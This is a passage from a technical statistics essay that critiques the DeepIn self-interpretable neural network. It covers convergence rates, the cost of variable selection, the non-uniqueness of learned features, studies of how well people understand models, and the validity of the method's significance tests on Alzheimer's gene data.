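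Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proves a similar result for ReLU networks and compositions of functions in general, where the slowest step determines the rate. For a multi-index model, the first step computes the weighted sums and the second combines them. A weighted sum of 200 inputs is infinitely smooth, which offsets its large number of variables. Even if the analysis counts its smoothness β as only 80, the exponent is 160/360, which equals the 4/9 for a function of five variables with β = 2. The sums therefore do not slow the rate.

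Schmidt-Hieber also shows that some flexible methods don't adapt in this way. For a target that depends on the sum of all d inputs, with β = 1, the network's rate is n^(−2/3). Wavelet methods, which build the function from fixed local waves in the original inputs, can't do better than n^(−2/(2+d)). With 200 inputs and 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.002 and 0.91.

Schmidt-Hieber's network can have any number of potential weights, but only a limited number of them can be nonzero. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* (Kohler and Langer, 2019) proves that a fully connected ReLU network does as well without this limit, a penalty or a narrow layer. The proof covers a class of functions that includes Bauer and Kohler's. For a function of d0 weighted sums with smoothness β of at least 1, the network's error is at most a constant times (log n)⁶ · n^(−2β/(2β+d0)).

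The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Assumption | Rate | Value at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Smooth function of 200 inputs, β = 2 | n^(−4/204) | 0.83 |
| Tang and Li | Nonlinear features of 200 inputs, β = 1 | n^(−2/202) | 0.91 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Inputs near a five-dimensional manifold, β = 2 | n^(−4/(4 + 5·log 200)) | 0.30 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Inputs exactly on such a manifold, β = 2 | n^(−4/9) | 0.017 |
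| Tan and colleagues (DeepIn) | Function of five weighted sums, β = 2 | n^(−4/9) | 0.017 |
| Kohler and Langer (standard network) | Function of five weighted sums, β = 2 | n^(−4/9) | 0.017 |

No method can improve on this exponent, because Stone's limit for a function of five variables applies even when the five sums are known. Tan and colleagues write that recovering the minimal structure "fundamentally improves generalization error". If they mean the exponent, this is wrong for targets that depend on a few weighted sums, because a standard network of the right size already achieves the best possible exponent.

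### What explicit recovery can still improve

Two methods can have the same exponent in their error rates but very different errors at a realistic sample size. In Kohler and Langer's theorem, the width of the network grows like n^(d0/(2(2β+d0))). For five features and 10,000 observations, ignoring constants again, the width is 13 units. Connecting 200 inputs to 13 units takes 2,600 weights. Putting a layer of five sums between them reduces this to 1,065 weights, or 115 if only ten of the inputs are relevant.

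Dividing these counts by n gives a rough estimation error of 0.26 for the standard network, 0.11 with the narrow layer, and 0.012 with the narrow layer and the right ten variables. The function of the five features adds about 0.017 in each case. The first layer's share of the error shrinks faster than the rest as n grows, so it does not affect the exponent, but it falls to the level of the rest only at about 190 million observations. These rough estimates agree with DeepIn's simulations, where a plain five-feature layer brought most of the improvement over a standard network.

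Explicit recovery may also help with tuning. The theorem for standard networks requires a depth and width that depend on β and d0, which are not known in advance. Tan and colleagues argue that people choose network sizes by habit or after a few trials and so miss the theoretical rate, whereas DeepIn adapts its size to the data. Kohler and Langer suggest a simpler remedy, which is to train networks of several sizes on half the data and keep the one that best predicts the other half. Training on half the data raises the error by about 36% at this rate, though retraining the chosen network on all the data can reverse some of that increase. A fair test of DeepIn would also tune the standard network's size, to separate the benefit of the structure from the benefit of a well-chosen size.

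The theory can't rank the methods at ordinary sample sizes. Kohler and Langer's proof uses a network at least 19.7 million units wide to approximate a function of five variables with β = 2. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that large constants are also why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples.

### The price of not knowing the structure

DeepIn's bound contains no charge for having to find the relevant variables, because its conditions already ensure that DeepIn finds them. Yang and Tokdar (2015), in *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, worked out what the search costs when a target depends on s of the d inputs and nobody knows which. Up to constants and logarithms, the smallest possible error is

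n^(−2β/(2β+s)) + s·log(d/s)/n.

The first term is the error from estimating the function, and the second is the error from searching for its variables. The second is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, divided by n. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five variables out of 200, and the logarithm of 2.5 billion is about 21.7. With 10,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the search therefore adds about 0.002 to an error of 0.017.

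Selecting variables adds much more to the prediction error rate when a study is small and has many variables. Choosing five genes out of the 48,157 expression profiles in the Alzheimer's data, with 295 samples, adds about 0.17, compared with 0.08 for estimating the function. Screening the genes first doesn't avoid this error if it ranks them by their relation to the test score in the same samples, because the error then arises in the screening step, which DeepIn's theorems don't cover.

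Identifying the right variables is harder than predicting well, because leaving out a weak variable barely raises the error but makes the selected set wrong. *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection in the context of high dimensionality* (Comminges and Dalalyan, 2012) establishes when correct selection is possible without assuming a form for the function. If the number of relevant variables stays fixed, log d must be small compared with n, where d is the total number of variables and n is the sample size. This is the same condition as for linear models. If the number of relevant variables grows, that number must also stay small compared with log n.

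The second condition is very strict. Splitting the range of each of 14 variables in half gives 16,384 cells, more than the 10,000 observations in the example. A variable could raise the target in half of these cells and lower it in the other half, averaging to no effect, and there would be too few observations per cell to detect this.

DeepIn's theorem nevertheless allows the number of relevant variables to grow as a power of n, because it doesn't cover arbitrary functions of those variables. It assumes strong signals, and in practice it also needs the target to depend on the variables through only a few sums. If a target depends on the average of 100 inputs, all 100 variables act in the same direction everywhere, and the data for each one help to estimate the same curve. Assuming a few sums makes it feasible to select many variables, so a user who doubts that assumption should also doubt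 a long list of selected variables.

### Whether gradient descent finds the features

The rates above, for both DeepIn and standard networks, apply to networks that minimize the training objective exactly or nearly so. Let Δ be the expected gap between the training loss a method reaches and the lowest loss possible for the same class of networks. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem shows that if Δ is larger than the optimal rate, the prediction error is of the same size as Δ. A method that stops 0.1 above the minimum therefore has an error of about 0.1, even if the optimal rate is 0.017.

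The first layer is a particular concern because training starts from random weights. With 100 inputs, a random direction is almost at right angles to any relevant one, with a typical cosine of 0.1, so the gradient turning the weights toward the relevant direction can be very weak at first.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, measured this difficulty for targets that depend on a single weighted sum z of normal inputs. They considered gradient descent that uses each observation once. The number of observations it needs depends on the simplest pattern in the target:

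- If the target has a linear trend in z, about d observations are enough.
- If it has no linear trend but a quadratic one, about d·log d are enough.
- If the first trend is cubic, as in z³ − 3z, it takes about d².

For 100 inputs, these numbers are roughly 100, 460 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The running example should be easy by this standard, because x3 has a linear effect and x1 + x2 a quadratic one.

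Ordinary training uses each observation many times, which helps with the hard cases. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reuse lets a network find many directions that a single pass would miss. After the second use, the weights can respond to the square of the target as well as to the target itself. The square of z³ − 3z has a quadratic trend, so close to d observations are again enough.

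*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) compares a two-layer network with kernel methods, which don't learn features, on targets that depend on several weighted sums of the inputs. If the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in two sums of 100 inputs, a kernel method needs about 100 million observations and the network about 22,000, ignoring constants. Training takes one large gradient step on the first layer and then fits the output layer. The result requires that both sums can be identified from the target's average curvature. Xu and Yu's toy example, in which training found the true direction at every width, also suggests that gradient descent can find such sums, though the example had only ten inputs.

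These results answer the objection for fairly simple targets, but mostly for normally distributed inputs and shallow networks. *Rate of convergence of over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimates* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2024) analyzes deep networks in which stochastic gradient descent learns all the weights, which is closer to practice. None of this work covers DeepIn's penalties, which could make the search harder. Early in training, the gradient toward a feature with a quadratic effect is small because the overlap is small, while the group lasso shrinks every row of B at full strength from the start. A strong penalty might therefore delete a row before it has turned toward the feature. Raising the penalties gradually, as DeepIn's 2024 predecessor did, should reduce this risk.

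### Large networks that predict well anyway

Many successful networks have far more weights than their training data would seem to justify. Schmidt-Hieber gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) found that test error often peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows. If redundancy does so little harm, removing it should not lower test error by much.

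This is a strong objection to any argument that only counts weights, including the rough estimates above. Training methods favor some solutions over others, so a network with a million weights can behave like a much smaller one. For example, copying every hidden unit in a layer and halving the outgoing weights doubles the layer's size without changing the network's predictions.

The objection is weaker when the data are noisy. A method that predicts each new case by copying the target of the nearest training case also copies that case's noise, so its error never falls below the noise variance, even with unlimited data. Large networks can fit noise less harmfully, by learning a function that is smooth except for narrow spikes around the training points, but they are not guaranteed to. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that some form of regularization or sparsity is essential for noisy regression data.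 Medical data are often much noisier than labeled photographs, so the success of image classifiers is weak evidence about performance on medical data.

Noise can't fully explain the standard network's error. In DeepIn's first simulated setting, the targets contained very little noise, yet the standard network had a large error. Unless the network greatly amplified the noise, most of its error came from wrong predictions between the training points.

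Surplus inputs make this problem worse in a way that surplus hidden units do not. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a five-dimensional cube, a new point's nearest neighbor is roughly an eighth as far away as an average point. With 200 dimensions, it is about 85% as far away, so a network has almost no close examples to learn from unless it ignores the irrelevant differences. Widening a hidden layer does not change these distances. The good performance of very wide networks is therefore a reason to doubt the value of pruning g, but it is much weaker evidence against reducing 200 inputs to five sums.

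## What the recovered features can and cannot tell a reader

As the running example showed, different sets of features can lead to exactly the same predictions. If A is any invertible square matrix, a network can replace B with AB, and its later layers can undo the change:

g(Bx) = g(A⁻¹(ABx)).

The data cannot favor one version over the other, so a reader can trust only the properties that all versions share.

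### What mixing leaves unchanged

Each column of AB is A times the matching column of B. A column of zeros in B therefore stays zero in AB, and because A is invertible, no other column becomes zero, so every version has the same relevant variables. The number of features also stays the same, but the individual features do not keep their meaning. For example, a reader could not tell from the pair x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + x2 − x3 that x3 has a separate effect.

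A reader can still learn more than a list of variables. In every version, x1 and x2 have equal weights in each row, so they affect the prediction only through their sum. The projection matrix

P = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B

collects all facts of this kind and is the same for B and AB. For the first four inputs it is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
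| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix P groups x1 with x2 and keeps x3 apart, which a plain list of selected variables would not do, but it contains no information about g. For example, the target (x1 + x2)·x3 has the same P, although x3 has no separate effect in it. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes the space with perpendicular features of unit length, but any rotation of them within the space would describe it equally well.

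A column's length does not measure how important its input is. With unit-length rows for x1 + x2 and x3, the columns of x1, x2 and x3 have lengths 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The rows x1 + x2 and x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3, also scaled to unit length, span the same plane, but their column lengths are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.07. A cutoff of 0.1 would keep x3 in the first version and delete it from the second, even though both networks make the same predictions. DeepIn's penalties favor some mixtures over others because of the size of the weights, not because the features are more meaningful.

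### DeepIn's condition for unique features

Tan, Liu and Lin try to single out one version of B. They require that

- the rows are linearly independent,
- the first nonzero entry of each row is positive,
- each row has length 1,
- the singular values of the matrix are positive and decreasing.

Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches space in its main directions. Tan, Liu and Lin write that the matrix is then identifiable, meaning only one matrix fits the true function, and cite a theorem by the statistician Ming Yuan.

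A small calculation shows that these requirements are not enough. Consider a target that depends on x1 and x2, and two candidate matrices:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.26, 0.63 |
| Second matrix | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.34, 0.45 |

Both matrices meet every requirement and span the whole plane of x1 and x2, so any function of the two inputs can be written using the features from either one. For example, if the target is x1·x2 and the features are z1 and z2, the later layers compute 1.25·z1·z2 − 0.75·z1² from the first matrix and 1.67·z1·z2 − 1.33·z1² from the second, with identical results for every input.

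The requirement on singular values rules out ties at most, because the singular values of any matrix can be listed in decreasing order. Perpendicular rows of unit length always produce ties, so ruling them out would exclude the pair x1 + x2 and x3, the most readable description of the running example. With five features, an invertible mixing matrix has 25 free parameters. Fixing the row lengths leaves 20, and the requirements on signs and order only restrict their range.

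Feature 2 could be a different sum in an equally good network. This affects any statement about "feature 2", including a test of whether it matters, but not the list of variables or the predictions.

### Restrictions that do fix single features

Yuan's theorem concerns a narrower class of functions, the additive index model. Ruan and Yuan (2010), in *Dimension reduction and parameter estimation for additive index models*, write it as

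f(x) = h1(α1ᵀx) + … + hq(αqᵀx),

so each weighted sum passes through its own curve, and the model adds up the results. Yuan (2011), in *On the Identifiability of Additive Index Models*, proves that the data determine the single sums if their weights are linearly independent and at most one curve is quadratic.

Additivity helps because mixing the features usually destroys it. For example, replacing the features in the target z1³ + z2³ with w1 = z1 + z2 and w2 = z1 − z2 gives (w1³ + 3·w1·w2²)/4, which contains a product and so is no longer a sum of separate curves. Quadratic curves are the exception, since z1² + z2² becomes (w1² + w2²)/2, which is still additive. Yuan shows that if several curves are quadratic, the data still determine the features behind the other curves, but not those behind the quadratic ones.

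Linear terms need a further rule to make them unique. In the running example, with s = x1 + x2, the target s² + x3 also equals (s² + 5s) + (x3 − 5s). Both forms are additive, so the data determine the feature x1 + x2, but x3 and x3 − 5·(x1 + x2) fit equally well as the other feature. Requiring the linear feature to be perpendicular to x1 + x2 leaves only x3. *Projection-pursuit Bayesian regression for symmetric matrix predictors* (2024) notes that models with several linear terms need an extra assumption of this kind, but omits it to keep the model flexible. Conventions remove smaller ambiguities. For example, *Generalised additive and index models with shape constraints* (2014) sets every curve to zero at zero and makes the absolute weights in each sum add up to 1.

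DeepIn's network g can multiply its features or combine them in any other way, so Yuan's theorem does not apply to it. Making g additive would determine most single features, but would reduce accuracy whenever the true features interact.

Two other rules leave g unrestricted. One ranks directions by how steeply the target changes along them, which it measures with the average gradient outer product, a matrix of averaged products of slopes. Ruan and colleagues discuss methods that learn features from this matrix. In the running example with independent standard normal inputs, the average squared slope is 16 along x1 + x2 and 1 along x3, so the rule returns these two features. But the result depends on the data as well as the target. If x1 and x2 averaged 1 instead of 0, the steepest direction would be x1 + x2 + 0.17·x3.

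The other rule is to prefer the features with the fewest nonzero weights. Tan, Liu and Lin suggest adding a penalty on the individual entries of B to do this. In the running example, x1 + x2 and x3 have three nonzero weights in total, and every other pair has at least four. But the rule can produce ties. The features x1 + x2, x2 + x3 and x1 − x3 lie in one plane and have two nonzero weights each, so any two of them describe the plane equally well.

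Even well-determined features can be hard to interpret. Ruan and Yuan fitted an additive index model to diabetes data with 768 observations of eight measurements. The fitted model has three weighted sums, each with nonzero weights on all eight measurements. Blood glucose has a weight of −0.24 in the first sum, 0.36 in the second and −0.05 in the third. The model then applies a curve to each sum, so these weights alone don't show whether higher glucose raises the predicted risk.

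### When the list of variables is not unique

Mixing does not change the list of relevant variables, but the list can be ambiguous when some inputs are exact copies of others, because the variables common to all sufficient sets may then not be sufficient themselves. According to Ruan and colleagues, a minimal set exists when the inputs have a positive density everywhere, and also when they are uniformly distributed on a hypercube, like a series of independent coin tosses. For such yes-or-no inputs, the list of variables is therefore unique even though the minimal weighted sum is not.

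A minimal sufficient set can be hard to find even when it exists. Suppose that gene 1 explains 5% of the variance in a test score, and that gene 2 has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with gene 1. In about 27% of samples of 295 patients, the number in the Alzheimer's data, gene 2 will correlate more strongly with the score than gene 1 does. Neighboring pixels raise the same problem. Ruan and colleagues prove that their model recovers exactly the right variables, but their proof assumes that the relevant inputs are independent of the irrelevant ones, so it doesn't cover these cases.

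If two genes are identical, DeepIn's penalties would tend to keep both. Using x1 alone with weight 1 gives a row of length 1 and a column of length 1. Splitting the weight into ½·x1 + ½·x2 keeps the total column length at 1 but shortens the row to 0.71, so the split has the lower penalty. The list isn't minimal, but it may be more useful to a biologist than an arbitrary choice between the two genes.

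Repeated runs give some idea of how stable a gene list is. On the Alzheimer's data, DeepIn kept 139 of the 192 screened genes on average, and Tan, Liu and Lin report the 64 genes common to all the runs. Ten runs picking genes at random would have shared about seven at most, so part of the selection is stable. However, keeping only the common genes has the same weakness as the definition of the minimal set. If half the runs select a gene and the other half select its near copy, the final list includes neither, although the prediction needs one of them.

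A relevant variable can also be missing because training failed to find it. Ruan and colleagues studied points where training can stop because no small change in the weights improves the fit. Their model reweights the inputs and passes them to a flexible kernel predictor. If the irrelevant variables are normally distributed and independent of the relevant ones, any such point with some predictive power excludes all the irrelevant variables. It may still miss relevant variables, such as one that matters only in combination with others that have zero weight. In this model, the selection of a variable is therefore stronger evidence that it is relevant than its absence is that it is irrelevant.

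Constant inputs are a harmless special case. If a pixel is black in every image, its weight has no effect on the loss. Ruan and colleagues' model cannot eliminate such a pixel, because its objective doesn't depend on that weight. An ordinary network trained without weight decay leaves the weight near its random starting value, but DeepIn's column penalty removes it.

### Pixel maps are easier to read than features

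Tan, Liu and Lin trained DeepIn to separate 5s from 6s and plotted the pixels that mattered for each digit. For a 5, these lie at the head in the upper right, at the neck, and along the stroke at the bottom, where a 6 is blank. For a 6, they form the connected part at the lower left and the curve on the right, where a 5 is blank. In a second test with images of clothes, the pixels for T-shirts lie at the sleeves and collar, and those for sneakers at the heel.

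These maps are easy to read because every pixel has a place in the image and neighboring pixels form visible shapes. They are also a good check that the network responds to the digit rather than to some accident of the data. But subtracting the average image of a 6 from that of a 5 would highlight much the same places, since each marked region contains ink in one digit and none in the other, so the maps add little to what a reader could see by comparing the two average images.

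The features behind the predictions are much harder to read. To tell all ten digits apart, DeepIn used 332 features of 457 pixels on average, or about 152,000 weights in B. Each feature can be drawn as an image of its weights, but mixing the features would change all of these images without changing any predictions, and the mixing matrix has about 110,000 free entries. For ten kinds of clothing, DeepIn kept 716 of the 784 pixels, so even a map of the selected pixels would cover 91% of the image. DeepIn was slightly more accurate than a standard network on both data sets, but a reader can learn very little from its structure at this size.

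Naming the features does not guarantee that they explain a network's predictions. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares how well simple models learn named concepts and the classes those concepts are supposed to explain. On bird photographs, the median score was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. A network that recognizes a species much more reliably than the bird's named parts is probably not using those parts to identify the species.

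### Do fewer inputs help people?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether people understand a model better when it has fewer inputs. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two models made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so differences in people's behavior came from how the model was presented.

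People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the eight-input formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices found the same results. Showing people a structure too large to take in can therefore make a model harder for them to predict, which is a reason to keep a self-interpretable network's structure small.

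Understanding the model better did not lead to better decisions. People followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although following the two-input model more closely would have improved their estimates. Both models seriously overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because they added $350,000 for each bathroom, and people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload was the cause. When they told some participants in a later experiment that the apartment was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared.

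*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) objects that such results do not generalize, because predicting the output of a linear model takes only simple multiplication. The objection is fair for DeepIn because its features still have to pass through a network. A reader could plot that network as a curve or a surface and read off its predictions if there were only one or two features, but no single plot can show all of it when there are five.

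*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* also includes an experiment with 125 participants. They marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts an image contained and guessed which of four classes a model had chosen for it. A comparison group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
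| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Shorter explanations saved people time and led to fewer mistakes about the concepts, but did not help them predict what the model would do. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. By this standard, a list of 64 genes is long, though geneticists may tolerate longer lists than the online workers in this study.

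How much a short explanation helps depends on its purpose. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks with simulated and real users. How accurately an explanation described the model mattered most for predicting the model's output and for checking whether the model used a forbidden input. Stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, mattered most for "what if" questions. The value of a short explanation depended on how much mental effort people could put in.

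Self-interpretable networks should be well suited to checks for forbidden inputs. If the column for gender is exactly zero, the network cannot use that variable. But it can still use other variables that reveal gender, such as an occupation or a purchase, so an inspector also needs to check what the selected variables reveal about gender.

An explanation that is correct by construction may still leave a reader unable to predict the network's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct the explanations were in a task where prior knowledge was no help. Moderately incorrect explanations made people worse at predicting the system's decisions, and making the explanations less correct than that had little further effect. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants learned to predict the decisions well.

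### Other targets and other data

A minimal representation is sufficient for one target, and it discards everything else. Suppose that a hospital has reduced its records to x1 + x2 and x3 to predict y, and later wants to predict other outcomes from the same two features. With independent standard normal inputs, the features keep the following shares of the predictable variance:

| New target | Share kept |
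|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 100% |
| x1 | 50% |
| x1·x2 | 50% |
| x1 − x2 | 0% |
| x4 | 0% |

The last two rows differ in where a reader can see what was lost. The list of relevant variables omits x4, so the list is enough to show that x4 is gone. But it includes both x1 and x2, so a reader can tell only from the weights that their difference is gone as well.

Later processing cannot restore information the features have lost. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) states the general assumption behind this, that a representation is independent of every other variable once the input is known. The representation therefore cannot hold information about a new target that is missing from the input, and it also lacks whatever the reduction removed. The numbers in the table are a worst case, because real inputs often overlap. If x4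 correlated strongly with x3, the features would also keep much of the information in x4. Storing the original measurements and learning a new B for each target avoids the problem.

A representation that is sufficient on the training data can be insufficient on new data, even for the same target. If the target depends on x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 in the training data, a network that keeps only x2 loses nothing. But if another hospital measures x2 with a different device, x1 and x2 could be unrelated there. When the target is x1 plus noise and both inputs have variance 1, the network's mean squared error beyond the noise would then rise from 0 to 2, compared with 1 for always predicting the average. A change in how often different inputs occur does less damage, as long as the target still depends on the inputs in the same way and the new cases resemble some of the old ones.

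A method can also find different directions when the data changes, even if its accuracy stays high. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested a post-hoc method that represents a concept as a direction inside a trained image network. For the concept "rock", the directions learned from two image collections scored 92.6% and 82.8% at ranking images with rocks above images without them. The cosine between the two directions was −0.02, so they were almost at right angles. Since both directions were useful for finding rocks, neither can be treated as the network's only direction for "rock".

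## Significance tests for variables and learned features

A list of selected variables comes without an error rate. Selection consistency describes only what happens with unlimited data, and the low false positive rates in DeepIn's simulations may not hold on real data.

A method with a low false positive rate can still select mostly irrelevant variables. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variables matter, and a method selects all ten along with 5% of the others. About 50 of its 60 selected variables are irrelevant. The expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected is called the false discovery rate, and here it is about 83%. A biologist who must test every selected gene in the laboratory will usually care more about the false discovery rate than the false positive rate.

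### What a p-value for an input means

The p-value of a variable is the probability that an irrelevant variable would look at least as important. If the test is valid, the p-values of irrelevant variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. A test's size is the share of irrelevant variables that come out significant, and its power is the share of relevant variables that do.

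The meaning of "irrelevant" depends on the test. In DeepIn's test, a variable is irrelevant if its column of B is zero. *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* (Dai, Shen and Pan, 2021) instead compares the lowest losses that any model could achieve with and without the variable. The paper proves that these are equal if the variable adds no information about the target to what the other inputs provide. The converse holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but not for squared error. A test that uses squared error should therefore treat x4 as irrelevant in the version of the running example where the noise grows with x4.

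Under both definitions, a variable's importance is what it adds to the other variables, not how it relates to the target on its own. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that two perfectly correlated variables both have zero importance when an analyst removes one at a time, even if they are highly predictive. A large p-value is therefore not evidence that a gene is unrelated to a disease.

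### DeepIn's test for a variable

Tan and colleagues test each selected variable in four steps:

1. Take the variable's column of the estimated B, which has d0 entries.
2. Estimate how much the entries would vary from sample to sample. This uses the derivatives of the network g, the size of its prediction errors, and a second network that predicts the inputs from the features.
3. Standardize the entries, so that those of an irrelevant variable behave like d0 independent standard normal numbers.
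4. Add up their squares and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with d0 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of such a sum.

With two features and standardized entries of 1.5 and 2.0, the sum of squares is 6.25 and the p-value is 0.044. Testing whether a column of B is zero makes sense even though B is not unique, because mixing the features leaves a zero column at zero.

The test loses power as the number of features grows, because every feature adds noise to the total. If a variable's true standardized column has a squared length of 10, the test detects the variable at the 5% level about 80% of the time with two features, but only about 15% of the time with 138.

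The printed formula for step 3 also has a problem, because it multiplies the whole list of weights in B by a matrix before picking out the entries for one variable. If the estimation errors of different variables are correlated, this mixes part of a relevant variable's signal into the statistic for an irrelevant one. For example, suppose two variables have one weight each, their estimation errors have a correlation of −0.5, and the relevant weight is ten standard errors from zero. The statistic for the irrelevant variable then centers on 3 instead of 0, and the test declares that variable significant about 85% of the time. Standardizing each variable's entries separately would avoid this.

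The test performed well in simulations. Tan and colleagues recomputed it 500 times by bootstrap in each of their four settings, with a correlation level of 0.2 and a significance level of 5%. Power was close to 1 for the relevant variables that DeepIn had selected, and size was close to 5% for most of the irrelevant ones. Inputs with stronger correlations, which are common among genes, would be a more demanding check of the formula.

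### DeepIn's test for a learned feature

Testing a feature requires fitting the network with and without it:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On each part, train a full network with all features and a reduced network without the feature in question.
3. For every case in a part, start from the prediction of that part's reduced network. Replace first its g and then its B with the full version from the other part, and record how much each replacement changes the prediction.
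4. Average the changes, combine the two parts, divide by the estimated standard deviation, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

Taking the full version from the other part prevents a network from being judged on the cases it was trained on. But it requires both parts to produce the same features in the same order, which DeepIn's conditions on B do not ensure.

Positive and negative changes can also cancel. With squared error, every case has equal weight in the average. In the running example, with x3 symmetric around zero, the reduced network without the feature x3 predicts (x1 + x2)², as does the full network with its second feature set to zero. All the changes are therefore zero, and the test cannot detect x3 with any amount of data. If x3 averaged 1 instead, the reduced network would learn to add 1 to its predictions, and the test could detect the difference. The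 test's power depends on where zero lies on a feature's scale.

Tan and colleagues checked the test's size in their third setting, which has ten features. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test rejected 3.1% of the time at the 5% level, so it was slightly conservative. However, they kept all ten features in this check. It confirms that the statistic is roughly normal when no feature has been removed, but not that the test does not find a superfluous feature significant.

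With 4,000 samples, the test's power was above 0.9 for the first eight features and about 0.1 for the last two. Tan and colleagues explain that the last two had small singular values, so removing them hardly changed the function. With 10,000 samples, the power for these two was much higher. On a data set of blog posts, the test rejected the null hypothesis almost every time for each learned feature. Tan and colleagues also call this rejection rate power, but the true features of real data are unknown, so some rejections could be errors.

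### The p-values of the Alzheimer's genes

The theory behind both tests requires d0 times s0, the number of weights in the minimal B, to be small compared with the number of samples. On the Alzheimer's data, DeepIn kept about 138 features and 139 genes on average, which gives about 19,000 weights for 295 samples. With so few samples, estimating how the weights vary together is hardly possible without strong further assumptions. The 138 weighted sums of 139 genes also determine the gene values almost completely, so nearly any other matrix of this size would work just as well.

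Tan and colleagues report p-values for the 64 genes that all their runs selected. Fourteen are above 0.05, so more than a fifth of these genes are not significant by DeepIn's own test. Another 36 p-values round to 0.0000.

At the other end, three p-values round to 1.0000. In a valid test, an irrelevant gene has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of such a p-value, so the chance of seeing even one among 64 irrelevant genes is about 0.3%. The squared length of an irrelevant gene's standardized column should average 138, the number of features, but a p-value this high means it is below about 83. The column penalty may have shrunk these columns, or the estimated variability may be too large. Either way, the chi-squared distribution does not fit, which casts doubt on the very small p-values too.

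Tan and colleagues report no correction for testing many genes at once. If all 64 genes were irrelevant, about three would still come out significant in a valid test at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the cutoff to 0.0008 and reduces the number of significant genes from 50 to 37. Of the six genes they single out for a possible role in Alzheimer's disease, only GBA, with a p-value of 0.0048, would no longer be significant.

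### Testing after selecting on the same data

Correcting for 64 tests is not enough if the same data determined which 64 genes to test. Suppose the screening before DeepIn's training ranked genes by the strength of their correlation with the test score, and no gene had any real effect. The 192 genes kept out of 48,157 would then be the 0.4% with the strongest chance correlations, and an ordinary test on the same samples would give each a p-value below about 0.004.

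DeepIn's proofs assume that selection has found the correct relevant variables and number of features, because selection consistency makes mistakes unlikely in large samples. But if the selection is exactly right, every remaining column of B is nonzero, so there is no irrelevant variable for the test to find. The test is useful only when selection has made a mistake, and the proofs do not cover that case.

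In *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), Leeb and Pötscher explain why large samples do not remove the difficulty. A variable whose effect is about as large as the sampling error enters the model in some samples but not others. The distribution of its estimated weight then depends heavily on the exact size of the effect, which the data cannot determine. They show that no method can estimate this distribution reliably for all effect sizes, even when the sample is large and the selection procedure is consistent. In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, they reach the same result for the distribution given the selected model. DeepIn's theory avoids such borderline variables only by assuming that signals are strong.

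The simplest solution is to select variables on one part of the data and test them on another, but with 295 samples this leaves only about 150 for each task. Selective inference uses all the data and measures how extreme a result is among the data sets that would have led to the same selection. For example, suppose a gene enters the list only if its test statistic exceeds 2.88 in absolute value. A gene with a statistic of 3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.003. But 68% of the irrelevant genes that pass the cutoff also reach 3 in absolute value, so the corrected p-value is 0.68.

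Working out which data sets lead to the same selection is much harder for a neural network. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) cites methods that do this for image segmentation, the image regions that a network responds to, and attention maps. These methods test particular outputs of trained networks and don't cover DeepIn's combination of screening, penalties and cutoffs.

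### Why every such test needs assumptions
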